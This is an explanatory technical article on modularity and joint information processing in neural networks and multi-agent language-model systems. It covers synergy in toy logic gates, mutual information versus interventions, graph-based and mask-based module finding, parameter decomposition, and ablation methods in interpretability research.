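# Modularity and Joint Information Processing in Neural Networks and Multi-Agent Systems

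## What it means for parts to produce a behaviour jointly

A neural network consists of many simple computing units joined by connections whose strengths are set during training. A multi-agent system consists of several programs, today usually language models, that work on a task in a shared environment. In either case, one can divide the system into parts and ask which part is responsible for a given behaviour. Often one part produces most of the behaviour, or several parts each contribute to it separately. In other cases the behaviour depends on a combination of parts, and inspecting them one at a time will miss this dependence. Modularity concerns how a system divides into parts, while joint information processing concerns what those parts do in combination.

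One example of such a combination is a small mechanism inside transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and its layers contain attention heads, components that move information from one position in the sequence to another. If a text contains the name "Mira Okafor" and, some lines later, "Mira" again, a trained transformer tends to predict "Okafor" next, even if the name never occurred in its training data. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, trained a transformer with two layers and one head per layer on a simplified version of this task and identified the mechanism from its weights. The first-layer head retrieves the token before "Okafor", which is "Mira", and stores it at the position of "Okafor". At the second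 "Mira", the second-layer head matches the current token against these stored records and retrieves the token at the matching position, "Okafor". Without the first step, the second has nothing to match, because "Okafor" and the later "Mira" initially share no information.

Researchers call the second head, or sometimes the pair, an induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes another way two heads produce the same result in GPT-2, an early language model. The earlier head passes on the position of a previous copy of the current token, and the later head shifts that position forward by one.

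*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gives groups of agents tasks that no member can solve from what it knows alone. In one task, four agents choose between three destinations in an emergency. All four share seven facts that favour a wrong choice, and each also has one private fact: the river stands just below the bridge to West City; a dam upstream is about to release water; a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town; a massive fire blocks the truck. The first two private facts together rule out West City, and the last two together rule out East Town, which leaves North Hill as the right answer.

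On three tasks of this kind, agents running OpenAI's GPT-4.1 chose correctly 0.8% of the time before any discussion, 23.3% of the time after discussing, and 73.3% of the time when each agent had all the facts. The private facts jointly determine the right answer, but the group mostly failed to combine them. A system's parts can therefore jointly hold information that its behaviour doesn't draw on.

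### Parts, target and inputs

A module is any part that an analyst treats as one unit. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) lists several candidates in a neural network: single neurons, attention heads, whole layers, groups of neurons, and directions, which are weighted mixtures of many neurons' activity. Groups of neurons alone give 2ⁿ candidates in a layer with *n* neurons.

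Agents seem easier to count than the parts inside a model. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) defines an agent system as a set of agents, a shared environment, a communication pattern and a coordination policy, and calls the system multi-agent if it has more than one agent. In such a system, an entire language model, with all its heads and layers, is a single module.

The target is the variable that stands for the behaviour, and it also has to be chosen. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had agents propose integers that must add up to a hidden number, with only "too high" or "too low" as feedback to the whole group. One possible target is the group's next error, predicted from the agents' current guesses. Another is two agents' next guesses, predicted from the same two agents' current guesses. These targets can give different answers.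 In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) concede that the theory does not specify the parts, the target or the timescale, and that any claim about joint behaviour holds only relative to those choices.

A part's contribution also depends on the inputs. An attention head that has little effect on English prose may be essential for computer code, so a measurement made on one set of prompts may not hold for another.

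Joint production concerns the parts of one system at one size. It is a different subject from the "emergent abilities" of language models, which are skills that larger models have and small ones lack. That term compares models of different sizes, and Riedl and Rosas point out that the jump in skill can be an artefact of how a test scores performance.

### Six toy systems

Real networks and groups of agents are too complex for a first look at these questions, so we start with six systems small enough to work out by hand. In each, two modules A and B output one bit each, and a fixed rule determines the target Y from the two bits.

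| A | B | Copy: Y = A | Duplicate: A and B are the same bit, Y = A OR B | Sum: Y = A + B | AND | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | never occurs | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | never occurs | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In every system except duplicate, two independent fair coin tosses set A and B, so each row has probability 1/4. In duplicate, one fair coin toss sets both bits, so the two rows that occur have probability 1/2 each.

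In Copy, module B contributes nothing. In Duplicate, the two modules always agree, so either alone would be enough. Sum adds the two modules' outputs, so each module's contribution doesn't depend on the other. AND gives 1 only if both modules do, OR gives 1 if at least one does, and XOR ("exclusive or") gives 1 exactly when the two differ. The two facts about the bridge combine roughly as an AND, because neither the high river nor the dam would be an emergency on its own.

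*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses three of these patterns to describe circuits, the subnetworks responsible for particular tasks. It treats circuits as combinations of AND, OR and "ADDER" gates, where ADDER corresponds to sum. If a component receives its input through an AND gate, cutting either sender ends the component's influence on the output. With an OR gate, both senders must be cut to end that influence, and with an ADDER gate, each cut weakens it. Trained networks fit these descriptions only approximately, so removing one sender of an OR gate may still shift the output a little. *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* (2022) uses the copy and XOR patterns as training tasks for small networks, because it is known in advance that copy requires no integration of the two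 inputs and that XOR requires both.

The sum system also shows that the same modules can compute different logical functions, depending on the target. If the target is whether the two coin tosses sum to 2, the system is AND. If the target is whether the sum is at least 1, it is OR, and if the target is whether the sum is odd, it is XOR.

### Measuring what a module reveals

To say how much a module's state reveals about the target, one needs a measure of uncertainty. Entropy is the standard one. For a variable Y that takes the value *y* with probability *p(y)*, it is

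$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\,\log_2 p(y)$$

and its unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a variable that never changes has 0, and a coin that lands heads one time in four has about 0.811. The conditional entropy *H(Y|A)* is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, once A is known. Mutual information is the difference between the two, or equivalently a sum over all pairs of values:

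$$I(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|A) = \sum_{a,y} p(a,y)\,\log_2\frac{p(a,y)}{p(a)\,p(y)}$$

It is zero when A and Y are statistically independent, and it reaches *H(Y)* when A settles Y completely.

For XOR the calculation is short. Y is 0 in two of the four rows and 1 in the other two, so *H(Y)* = 1 bit. Now suppose A = 0. Then Y equals B, which is a fair coin. If A = 1, Y is the opposite of B, again a fair coin. The uncertainty is 1 bit before one learns A and 1 bit after, so *I(A;Y)* = 0. The second formula gives the same result: each of the four combinations of A and Y has probability 1/4, which is exactly 1/2 × 1/2, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. By symmetry *I(B;Y)* = 0 too. But someone who knows both A and B knows Y for certain, so *H(Y|A,B)* = 0 and

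$$I(A,B;Y) = 1 - 0 = 1 \text{ bit}$$

Two modules can together carry all the information about a target even when neither carries any alone. Griffith and Koch (2012), in *Quantifying synergistic mutual information*, call this the canonical example of synergy, which is information about the target that is available only from several modules together.

AND is a less pure case, because each input alone carries some information about the output. Y is 1 in one row of four, so *H(Y)* = 0.811 bits. If A = 0, Y must be 0 and no uncertainty remains. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) makes this point about both inputs. If A = 1, Y equals B and a full bit of uncertainty remains. The average is 0.5 bits, so A carries 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits, and so does B. *Functional Information Decomposition* (2025) gives the same values. The two amounts add up to about 0.62 bits, which is less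 than the 0.811 bits that the pair carries. OR has the same numbers because it is AND with 0 and 1 swapped.

Whether a behaviour counts as joint depends on how the system is divided into parts. For example, the state of XOR can be described by B and a new bit C, which is 1 when A and B differ. The pair (C, B) contains the same information as (A, B), and C and B are also independent fair coins. But Y = C, so under this description XOR becomes copy, with one module carrying the whole bit and the other contributing nothing. This matters for neural networks, where it is rarely obvious whether neurons or mixtures of neurons are the natural units.

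Something similar happens when an analyst adds a module to the list. Griffith and Koch add a third variable to XOR and conclude that the set as a whole no longer has any synergy, because the new variable specifies Y by itself. In a network, any component late enough in the computation may play the same role, since it carries the result that earlier components computed jointly. Whether the behaviour counts as joint then depends on whether the list of modules includes that late component.

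Finally, how much each module tells us about Y on its own depends on the distribution of the inputs, even when the rule stays the same. If A and B are each 1 only one time in ten, the XOR output Y equals 1 nine times in ten when A is 1 and one time in ten when A is 0. Each module alone now provides about 0.21 bits of information about Y, out of 0.68 for the pair.

### Observing and intervening

Mutual information describes what an observer could infer from watching the system run. It does not by itself show what would happen if someone changed a module.

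The notation for that second kind of question is the do-operator, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. *P(Y | A = 0)* is the distribution of Y in those cases where A happens to be 0. *P(Y | do(A = 0))* is the distribution of Y when an experimenter forces A to 0 and leaves the rest of the system to run as it would. The duplicate system separates the two. Whenever A is observed at 0, B is 0 as well, since the same coin toss sets both, and therefore Y is 0:

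$$P(Y = 1 \mid A = 0) = 0$$

Force A to 0, however, and B still follows the coin. Half the time B is 1, and then so is Y:

$$P(Y = 1 \mid do(A = 0)) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

A small change to copy gives a more extreme case. One coin toss sets both A and B, but Y still equals A, so B has no influence on anything. Observing B is enough to predict Y perfectly, but forcing B to either value does not change Y.

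Observing an input and setting it give the same output probabilities in the sum, AND, OR, XOR and ordinary copy systems. Jansma (2025), in *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components*, explains that this holds for logic gates with independent inputs because A and B have no common cause. It almost never holds in trained networks, where heads in one layer all receive the output of the previous layer, which is enough to correlate their activity. Jansma concludes that a measure of causal influence has to rest on interventions, because the joint distribution of the observed variables does not determine that influence.

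Interpretability research went through the same argument in practice. A probe is a small classifier that learns to read some property, say the grammatical role of a word, from a network's internal activity. Probes became popular in the late 2010s, but as Mueller and colleagues recount, the studies often did not verify that the network used what the probe could read. Interventions address that directly. The usual quantity is the indirect effect of a module *z* on some measure *m* of the output, for an input *x*:

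$$IE = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid do(z = z_2))$$

Here *z*₁ is the module's value in a normal run and *z*₂ is a replacement, such as zero, the module's average value, or its value on another input. Ablation, which removes a module's contribution, is an intervention of this form. Language models are unusually convenient to ablate because an experimenter can rerun the same input as often as needed with any internal value overwritten.

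### Three readings of "no module does it alone"

The phrase "no module does it alone" can mean at least three things: that no single module's state predicts the behaviour, that no single module suffices for the behaviour when the others are removed, or that every module is necessary, so that removing any one of them destroys the behaviour. The first is a claim about observation, and the other two are claims about intervention.

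In this comparison, AND, OR and XOR each start with A = B = 1, and removing a module means setting its output to 0. The behaviour to preserve is the intact system's output, which is 1 for AND and OR and 0 for XOR.

| Reading | AND | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No single module's state predicts Y | false (0.311 bits each) | false (0.311 bits each) | true (0 bits each) |
| No single module suffices when the other is removed | true | false | true |
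| Removing either module changes the output | true | false | true |

Testing how well modules predict the target does not distinguish AND from OR, even though removing a module breaks an AND system but not an OR system. Removal tests do distinguish those two, but they do not distinguish AND from XOR, even though a single module gives some information about the target in AND and none in XOR. Using only one kind of test therefore puts two different systems in the same class.

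The answers to the removal questions also hold only for this starting point. If XOR starts at A = 1 and B = 0, setting B to 0 changes nothing because B is already 0. If AND and OR start at A = B = 0, replacing either module's output alone with 1 changes the output of OR but not of AND, which reverses the earlier result.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes two ways to copy internal values from one run of a network into another, and the result of one does not imply the result of the other. Copying values from a corrupted prompt into a normal run tests what is necessary to maintain a behaviour, which exposes both inputs of an AND gate. Copying normal values into a corrupted run tests what is sufficient to restore the behaviour, which exposes both inputs of an OR gate.

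Showing that a module is sufficient to restore a behaviour also does not show that it can produce the behaviour alone. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron turns the mixture of the two words into the prediction. Restoring the neuron's normal value in a corrupted run is enough to bring back the right answer, but that value comes from a run in which the head and both words were intact, and the neuron depends entirely on them to compute it.

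The second and third rows of the table must agree when there are two modules, because removing one leaves the other by itself. With three modules, they can differ. Suppose Y is 1 when at least two of the three modules output 1, a rule that Jansma uses to discuss sufficient causes, and all three start at 1. Any two modules keep Y at 1, so none is necessary, but none is sufficient when the other two are removed. The opposite happens if Y is 1 when an odd number of the three modules output 1. Removing one module changes Y to 0, so every module is necessary. Removing two leaves Y at 1, so each module is also sufficient by itself.

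Induction heads in larger networks are more like the two-out-of-three rule than a clean AND. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) examined a trained transformer with several heads per layer and found three first-layer heads that retrieve the preceding token. In ablations, each of the three was enough to raise at least one of the strongest second-layer induction heads above chance accuracy. Copying still requires both an earlier and a later head. But because several heads can fill the earlier role, an experimenter who removes the first-layer heads one at a time may see little effect and wrongly conclude that the first layer does not matter.

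## Finding the modules in a trained network

Attention heads are convenient modules because they are built into the transformer architecture. But training can spread one computation over several heads, or give one neuron a role in several computations. Researchers have therefore looked for modules in the trained network. Some search for clusters in its weights, and others search for parts that perform a particular function. More recent methods split the parameters into pieces that need not correspond to neurons or heads.

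### Weights as a graph

A network's neurons and weights form a graph, and one can look for groups of neurons with many connections inside them and few between them. Michelle Girvan and Mark Newman proposed the usual score for such a division, the modularity score Q, for graphs of any kind. In a graph with *M* directed connections it is

$$Q = \sum_{i}\left(\frac{m_i}{M} - \frac{s_i}{M}\cdot\frac{r_i}{M}\right)$$

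The sum runs over the groups. For group *i*, *m*ᵢ is the number of connections inside it, *s*ᵢ is the number of all connections that start at one of its neurons, and *r*ᵢ is the number of all connections that end at one. The subtracted term is the share of connections expected inside the group if neurons were connected at random but each kept its number of connections. Q is therefore the share of connections that fall inside groups minus the share expected by chance.

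An example network has six neurons, a to f. Neurons a, b and c all connect to one another, as do d, e and f, and a single link joins c to d. Each of these seven links counts once in each direction, so *M* = 14.

| Partition | Share inside groups | Share expected by chance | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b, c} and {d, e, f} | 12/14 | 1/2 | 0.36 |
| {a, b, d} and {c, e, f} | 4/14 | 1/2 | −0.21 |
| All six in one group | 1 | 1 | 0 |

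With two groups of equal size, Q cannot exceed 0.5. In practice, algorithms approximate the partition with the highest Q, because an exact search takes too long on all but small graphs.

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) uses a related score, the normalised cut. For each group, it divides the total weight of the connections that leave the group by the total weight of all connections attached to the group's neurons, and then adds up the results:

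$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)}$$

A lower normalised cut means a more modular network. The best partition of the six neurons has a normalised cut of 1/7 + 1/7, or about 0.29. Dividing this by the number of groups gives roughly the share of connection weight that crosses a boundary, which is one seventh here.

The experiments used image classifiers with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. After training, the researchers pruned 90% of each network's weights and clustered the remaining neurons into four groups. For comparison, they shuffled the weights within each layer 320 times and clustered each shuffled version. The table counts the networks that were more modular than all 320 of their shuffled versions. Dropout is a training technique that switches off neurons at random.

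| Images | Without dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The differences are reliable on two of the three datasets, but small. On Fashion-MNIST without dropout, the average normalised cut was 1.88, compared with 1.99 for the shuffled versions. About 47% of the connection weight crossed a boundary, and 50% would be expected by chance.

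Two further controls tested where the clusters come from. In the first, networks trained on random noise with random labels, which they could not learn, were no more modular after pruning than their shuffled versions. When the researchers cut the noise dataset to 3,000 images, few enough to memorise, all ten networks trained without dropout were more modular than their shuffled versions. Clusters therefore seem to accompany learning, even rote learning, rather than training alone. The second control shuffled only the weights that had survived pruning, which kept the pattern of connections intact. The trained networks were still more modular, so the strengths of the weights matter as well as their positions.

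None of this shows what a cluster does. When the researchers silenced clusters one layer at a time, some had a larger effect than random sets of the same number of neurons, but many had little practical effect. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), from the same research project, later replaced the paper and also found that dropout makes weights more clusterable.

### Learned weight masks

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2021) started from a function and searched for the weights that perform it. They trained a network, froze its weights and gave each weight a learnable probability of being kept. They then trained these probabilities on a single subtask, with a penalty that favoured removing weights, and dropped every weight whose probability was below one half. The remaining weights are the module for that subtask. The method only keeps or removes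 weights, because rescaling them could create a function that the network never learned.

They used these masks to test for two properties. A network specialises if it uses different weights for different functions. It reuses a module if it uses the same weights each time it performs the same function.

For specialisation, they trained networks to add or multiply two numbers modulo 100, with the same input and output units for both operations. The masks for addition and multiplication overlapped more in the input and output layers and less in the hidden layers, which suggests some specialisation. For reuse, the networks had to compute two sums, *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, each with its own input and output units. A network with one reusable adder would need many of the same weights for both sums. In a plain feedforward network, the accuracies were:

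| Weights left in the network | Accuracy on *a* + *b* | Accuracy on *c* + *d* |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Only those in the mask for *a* + *b* | 100% | 1% |
| All except those in the mask for *a* + *b* | 20% | 94% |

There are 100 possible answers, so chance accuracy is 1%. The network had learned addition twice, in largely separate weights. It received only one pair of numbers at a time, so it did not need two adders working in parallel. Recurrent networks separated the two even more cleanly, with 2% and 100% in the last row.

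Csordás and colleagues suggest that routing makes it hard for a network to share an adder. The network must bring numbers from two places into a common format, and the weights that move the numbers also transform them. In their experiments, whether two functions shared weights depended more on where the inputs and outputs were than on how similar the functions were. A module in this sense is therefore tied to the location of its inputs and outputs as well as to its operation.

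Image classifiers also had weights specific to individual classes. Removing the weights that only one class required lowered accuracy sharply on that class and very little on the others. Without the weights for "airplane", a network tended to label airplanes as birds or ships, which also appear against blue backgrounds.

### Do separate connections produce separate functions?

Graph clustering and weight masks define a module differently, and the two kinds of module need not coincide. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, tested the relationship in networks whose structural modularity they set in advance. Each network had two sub-networks of 100 neurons each. Each sub-network was fully connected internally, and a chosen fraction *p* of the 10,000 possible connections ran in each direction between the two, ranging from a single connection to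 all of them.

Each sub-network received an image of one handwritten digit. The whole network had to report one of the digits if both were even or both were odd, and the other digit if one was even and one was odd. A sub-network could therefore recognise its own digit and send its partner a single bit indicating whether that digit was even or odd.

Q has a simple form in this design. With *N* neurons in each sub-network, there are 2*N*² connections inside the sub-networks and 2*N*²*p* between them, and chance would put half of all connections inside:

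$$Q = \frac{2N^2}{2N^2(1+p)} - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1-p}{2(1+p)}$$

Whether a sub-network specialises in its own digit is harder to define, so Béna and Goodman used three measures:

- **Bottleneck.** They passed each sub-network's output through a layer of only five neurons and retrained the connections after that layer to recognise one digit or the other. Without the narrow layer, retraining worked well even when the sub-network's recurrent weights were random, because its activity still held so much of the image.
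- **Weight mask.** They trained a mask that kept 5% of the network's weights to recognise one digit, and counted how many of those weights lay in each sub-network. Masks can find well-performing subnetworks even in random networks, so they also checked that masks did substantially better in trained ones.
- **Correlation.** They compared a sub-network's activity on pairs of inputs that had one digit in common. If the sub-network specialises in that digit, its activity should stay similar when only the other digit changes.

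Each measure gives a score *m* for a sub-network on its own digit and on its partner's digit. The degree of specialisation is

$$\frac{m_{own} - m_{other}}{m_{own} + m_{other}}$$

which is 1 for complete specialisation in its own digit, 0 for none, and −1 for complete specialisation in the partner's digit. A sub-network that scored 0.9 on its own digit and 0.3 on the other would have a specialisation of 0.5.

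All three measures rose with Q, but only near its maximum did they rise much:

| Q | Fraction *p* | Connections each way | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.18 | about 1,800 | Little or no specialisation |
| 0.40 | 0.11 | about 1,100 | Mask measure starts to rise substantially |
| 0.49 | 0.01 | about 100 | Bottleneck and correlation measures start to rise |

A Q of 0.35 is 70% of the maximum for two groups, and close to the score of the six-neuron graph, whose two groups look obvious when drawn. Yet at this Q, these networks still have about 1,800 connections in each direction between the groups, for a message that needs only one bit. Béna and Goodman acknowledge that the small size of the message may explain why specialisation appears so late. A task that required more communication might shift the threshold.

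The journal version, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025), keeps the main result. It uses sub-networks of 25 neurons and replaces the bottleneck and mask measures with a probe and an ablation test. Specialisation was still weak above a Q of 0.4 and rose sharply only near the maximum Q.

The explanation now includes more than the number of connections. Specialisation increased when neurons or connections were scarce and when each sub-network saw only its own digit, and it disappeared when the two digits were strongly correlated. It also varied within a single run. In networks with many connections between the sub-networks, it fell as soon as they began to communicate. A single specialisation score for a module may therefore average over quite different states.

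The journal version also describes a division of labour that its measures do not detect. When each sub-network had its own output, one often made all the decisions while the other supplied context. The deciding sub-network needed information about both digits, so the measures classed it as unspecialised, although deciding and supplying context are arguably two specialised roles.

Functional separation can also come with only moderate structural separation. In *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025) trained recurrent networks on tasks such as holding two bits in memory, and penalised mutual information between two groups of neurons. The groups developed clearly different functions but only moderately separate connections, and the functions separated before the connections did. Because the penalty pushed the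 groups apart, the result shows only that this combination is possible, and ordinary training may not produce it. Still, a high structural score is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for a network to have specialised modules.

### Grouping units by similarity

Masks and specialisation measures require someone to name the functions first. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) avoided this by measuring the similarity between every pair of neurons in a layer. They treated the similarities as connection strengths and searched for the partition with the highest Q.

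Similarity can mean two things here. Upstream similarity compares how two neurons respond to inputs, and downstream similarity compares how they affect the output. One of their upstream measures is the size of the covariance between two neurons' activities *h*ᵢ and *h*ⱼ over *K* inputs. One of their downstream measures is the average second derivative of the loss *L*, the error that training minimises:

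$$S^{up}_{ij} = \frac{1}{K-1}\left|\sum_{k}(h_i(x_k)-\bar h_i)(h_j(x_k)-\bar h_j)\right| \qquad S^{down}_{ij} = \frac{1}{K}\left|\sum_k \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial h_i\,\partial h_j}\right|$$

The second derivative is non-zero when the effect of nudging one neuron depends on the value of the other.

The toy systems show why upstream and downstream similarity can differ. We can replace the loss with the output Y and write AND as AB, OR as A + B − AB, and XOR as A + B − 2AB. The downstream similarity of A and B is then 1 for AND and OR, 2 for XOR, and 0 for sum. Their upstream similarity is 0 in all four systems because A and B are independent coin tosses. In the variant of copy where one coin toss sets both modules, the upstream similarity is as high as it can be for two fair coins, but the downstream similarity is 0 because B has no effect on Y.

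Lange and colleagues compared eight such measures, four upstream and four downstream, on 249 small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. Measures of the same kind mostly agreed on which neurons belonged together. Upstream and downstream measures agreed very little, even in the same layer of the same network. Much of the agreement among downstream measures was already present in untrained networks, whereas upstream measures came to agree only through training. The study covers only small networks on one simple task, and Lange and colleagues say it is unclear whether that task has a meaningfully modular solution.

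Dropout raised Q more than any other regularisation Lange and colleagues tried, although they had also expected it to lower Q by spreading functions over many neurons. The number of clusters hardly changed. The neurons within each cluster had become near-copies of one another, perhaps so that one could replace another when dropout silenced it. Lange and colleagues suggest that this redundancy may also explain the effect of dropout on clusters of weights. If so, part of the modularity in the pruned networks reflects duplication rather than a division of labour.

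### Splitting the parameters

Parameter decomposition writes a network's weights as a sum of new pieces, whereas the methods above sort existing neurons or weights into groups. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition. Each component has a value for every parameter in the network. The components must add up to the original network, each should be as simple as possible, and any one input should need as few of them as possible. To decide which components an input needs, the method estimates how much each contributes to the output and keeps only the highest-ranked ones active (*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, 2025).

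This was expensive and sensitive to its settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced it with a cheaper method that also recovered known mechanisms in toy models more accurately. The new method splits each weight matrix *W* into subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top}$$

A subcomponent measures how far the incoming activity points in one direction, *V*, and adds a proportional amount of another direction, *U*, to the output. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for networks that store more features than they have neurons. One can also combine subcomponents from several matrices into a larger component.

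A second network predicts the causal importance *g* of each subcomponent for a given input, from 0 to 1. Training multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between *g* and 1, so a subcomponent with an importance of 1 stays intact, and one with an importance of 0 may shrink by any amount or vanish. Training pushes the importances towards 0 while keeping the network's output close to the original under these random changes.

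Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, added a search for the combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents whose removal damages the output most. Unimportant subcomponents should be removable in any combination, not just all at once. Suppose one subcomponent raises the score of a word by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so they would pass as unimportant in a test that removes only the whole set. Removing either alone changes the score by 3, so both count as important under the stricter test.

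On toy models with known structure, these methods have recovered mechanisms that do not correspond to single neurons, heads or layers, including some with overlapping directions of activity. Bushnaq and colleagues also report that earlier work recovered induction heads from a transformer trained on a toy induction task.

Their own test case was a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. About 10,000 subcomponents remained in use after training, and an average of 205 were active at each token. Nobody knows the model's true mechanisms, so the main check is how well the subcomponents reproduce its behaviour. With every subcomponent fully active, the prediction error was 2.72, against 2.71 for the original model. With only the subcomponents whose importance was above zero, the error was 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training.

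The search for damaging combinations gave a less favourable result. The divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps but 25.3 after 160. Removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore changes the predictions a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable, but this result still limits the claim that the subcomponents can be removed in any combination.

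In the attention layers, subcomponents typically spanned several heads. If subcomponents are closer to the real mechanisms than heads are, removing one head at a time removes parts of several mechanisms without completely removing any of them.

### Partitions and joint behaviour

A partition identifies the parts whose joint behaviour can be measured, but it does not show whether they act jointly. Even with the cleanest partition, the output can depend on the XOR of the modules' signals. Suppose Béna and Goodman's two sub-networks specialise completely, and each sends the other one bit indicating whether its digit is odd. Which digit to report depends on whether exactly one digit is odd, which is the XOR of the two bits. In the 2021 version of the task, each possible first digit occurs with four second digits of the same parity and four of the opposite parity. One digit alone therefore carries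 0 bits about which to report, while both together carry 1 bit.

Clustering by pairwise similarity can miss such a relationship. If three neurons carry A, B and their XOR, every pair is independent, although any two determine the third. An upstream method based on covariance therefore has no basis for grouping them. Lange and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. One alternative is to build the graph from the synergy between components instead of their similarity.

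The partition also determines whether a joint effect appears between modules or inside one, as the two descriptions of XOR showed. Upstream clustering tends to put near-copies in the same module, so comparisons between modules miss their redundancy. Clustering by second derivatives tends to group neurons whose effects depend on one another, so the resulting modules will tend to look independent partly because of the clustering method.

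## Removing one module at a time

Partitioning a system gives candidate modules, and the most direct way to test what one of them contributes is to ablate it. The result depends on what replaces the module's output and on how the remaining modules respond to the ablation.

### An ablation step by step

GPT-2 small, the smallest version of GPT-2, completes the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". Researchers call this task indirect object identification and often use it as a test case. To find out whether a particular attention head contributes, an experimenter would:

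1. choose the module, here the head's output;
2. choose a replacement value;
3. choose the inputs, for example many prompts of the same form with different names;
4. choose the outcome, for example the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one;
5. run each prompt normally and record the outcome;
6. run it again with the head's output overwritten, so that every later module recomputes its own output;
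7. subtract the first outcome from the second and average over the prompts.

The replacement value determines which information is removed. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Overwriting a module with zeros removes everything it carried, including that the sentence is in English and concerns a location. Overwriting it with the value it takes on "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, and using its value on an Italian translation of the original sentence changes only the language.

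The measured effect of removing a module also depends on the choice of outcome. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The same increase of 2 in a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Accuracy is an even cruder measure, because if several heads each add a little to the right answer's score, the one that happens to push it past the wrong answer's may look like the only one that matters. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore prefer the difference between the right and wrong answers' logits, although this can mislead as well. If a damaged model strongly favours the wrong answer, further damage may flatten its predictions and look like an improvement.

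### What to put in the module's place

Ablating a module means replacing its output with some other value, because later modules still need an input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways the replacement can harm performance. Deletion is the loss of information that the module carried about the input, and only this effect reflects the module's contribution. Spoofing is the insertion of misleading information, so that later modules may process the prompt as if it were a different one or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

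Three toy systems show how the usual replacement values can introduce error of their own. Module B outputs −1 or +1 with equal probability. Depending on the system, module A either always outputs +1 or has the same distribution as B but is independent of it. The table gives the average squared error in the output Y after replacing A with zero, its mean, its value on another random input, or the constant that minimizes this error.

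| System | Zero | Mean | Resampled | Best constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is always +1, Y = A × B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A is −1 or +1, Y = A × B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A is −1 or +1, Y = A² × B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the first and third systems, Y equals B for every value A takes in normal operation, so the errors in those rows come entirely from spoofing. A never takes the value zero, and in the third system it never takes its mean value either. In the second system, Y does depend on A, and every replacement removes the same information, but a resampled value has the wrong sign half the time, which doubles the error.

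The last column is Li and Janson's proposal, optimal ablation. It replaces the module's output with the constant

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}\left[L\big(M_A(X,a),\,M(X)\big)\right]$$

where *M(X)* is the intact model's prediction on input X, *M*_A*(X,a)* is its prediction with module A set to *a*, and *L* measures how far apart the two are. In practice, gradient descent finds the constant, starting from the mean. No other replacement that ignores the input can do better on average. A random replacement amounts to an average over many constants, and each of them is at least as bad as the best one. Whatever additional loss zero, mean or resampled values cause must therefore come from spoofing. The best constant may still spoof to some extent, since every possible value might carry some message to later modules.

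Li and Janson compared the methods on the attention heads and MLP layers (the blocks of neurons that alternate with attention layers) of GPT-2 small, using the indirect object identification task. One method, counterfactual replacement, replaces a module's value with its value on a matched prompt that has different names. Matched prompts share most of their words, so the replacement rarely conflicts with the rest of the network's activity.

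| Replacement value | Loss under optimal ablation as a share of loss under this method (median) | Rank correlation with counterfactual replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resampled | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

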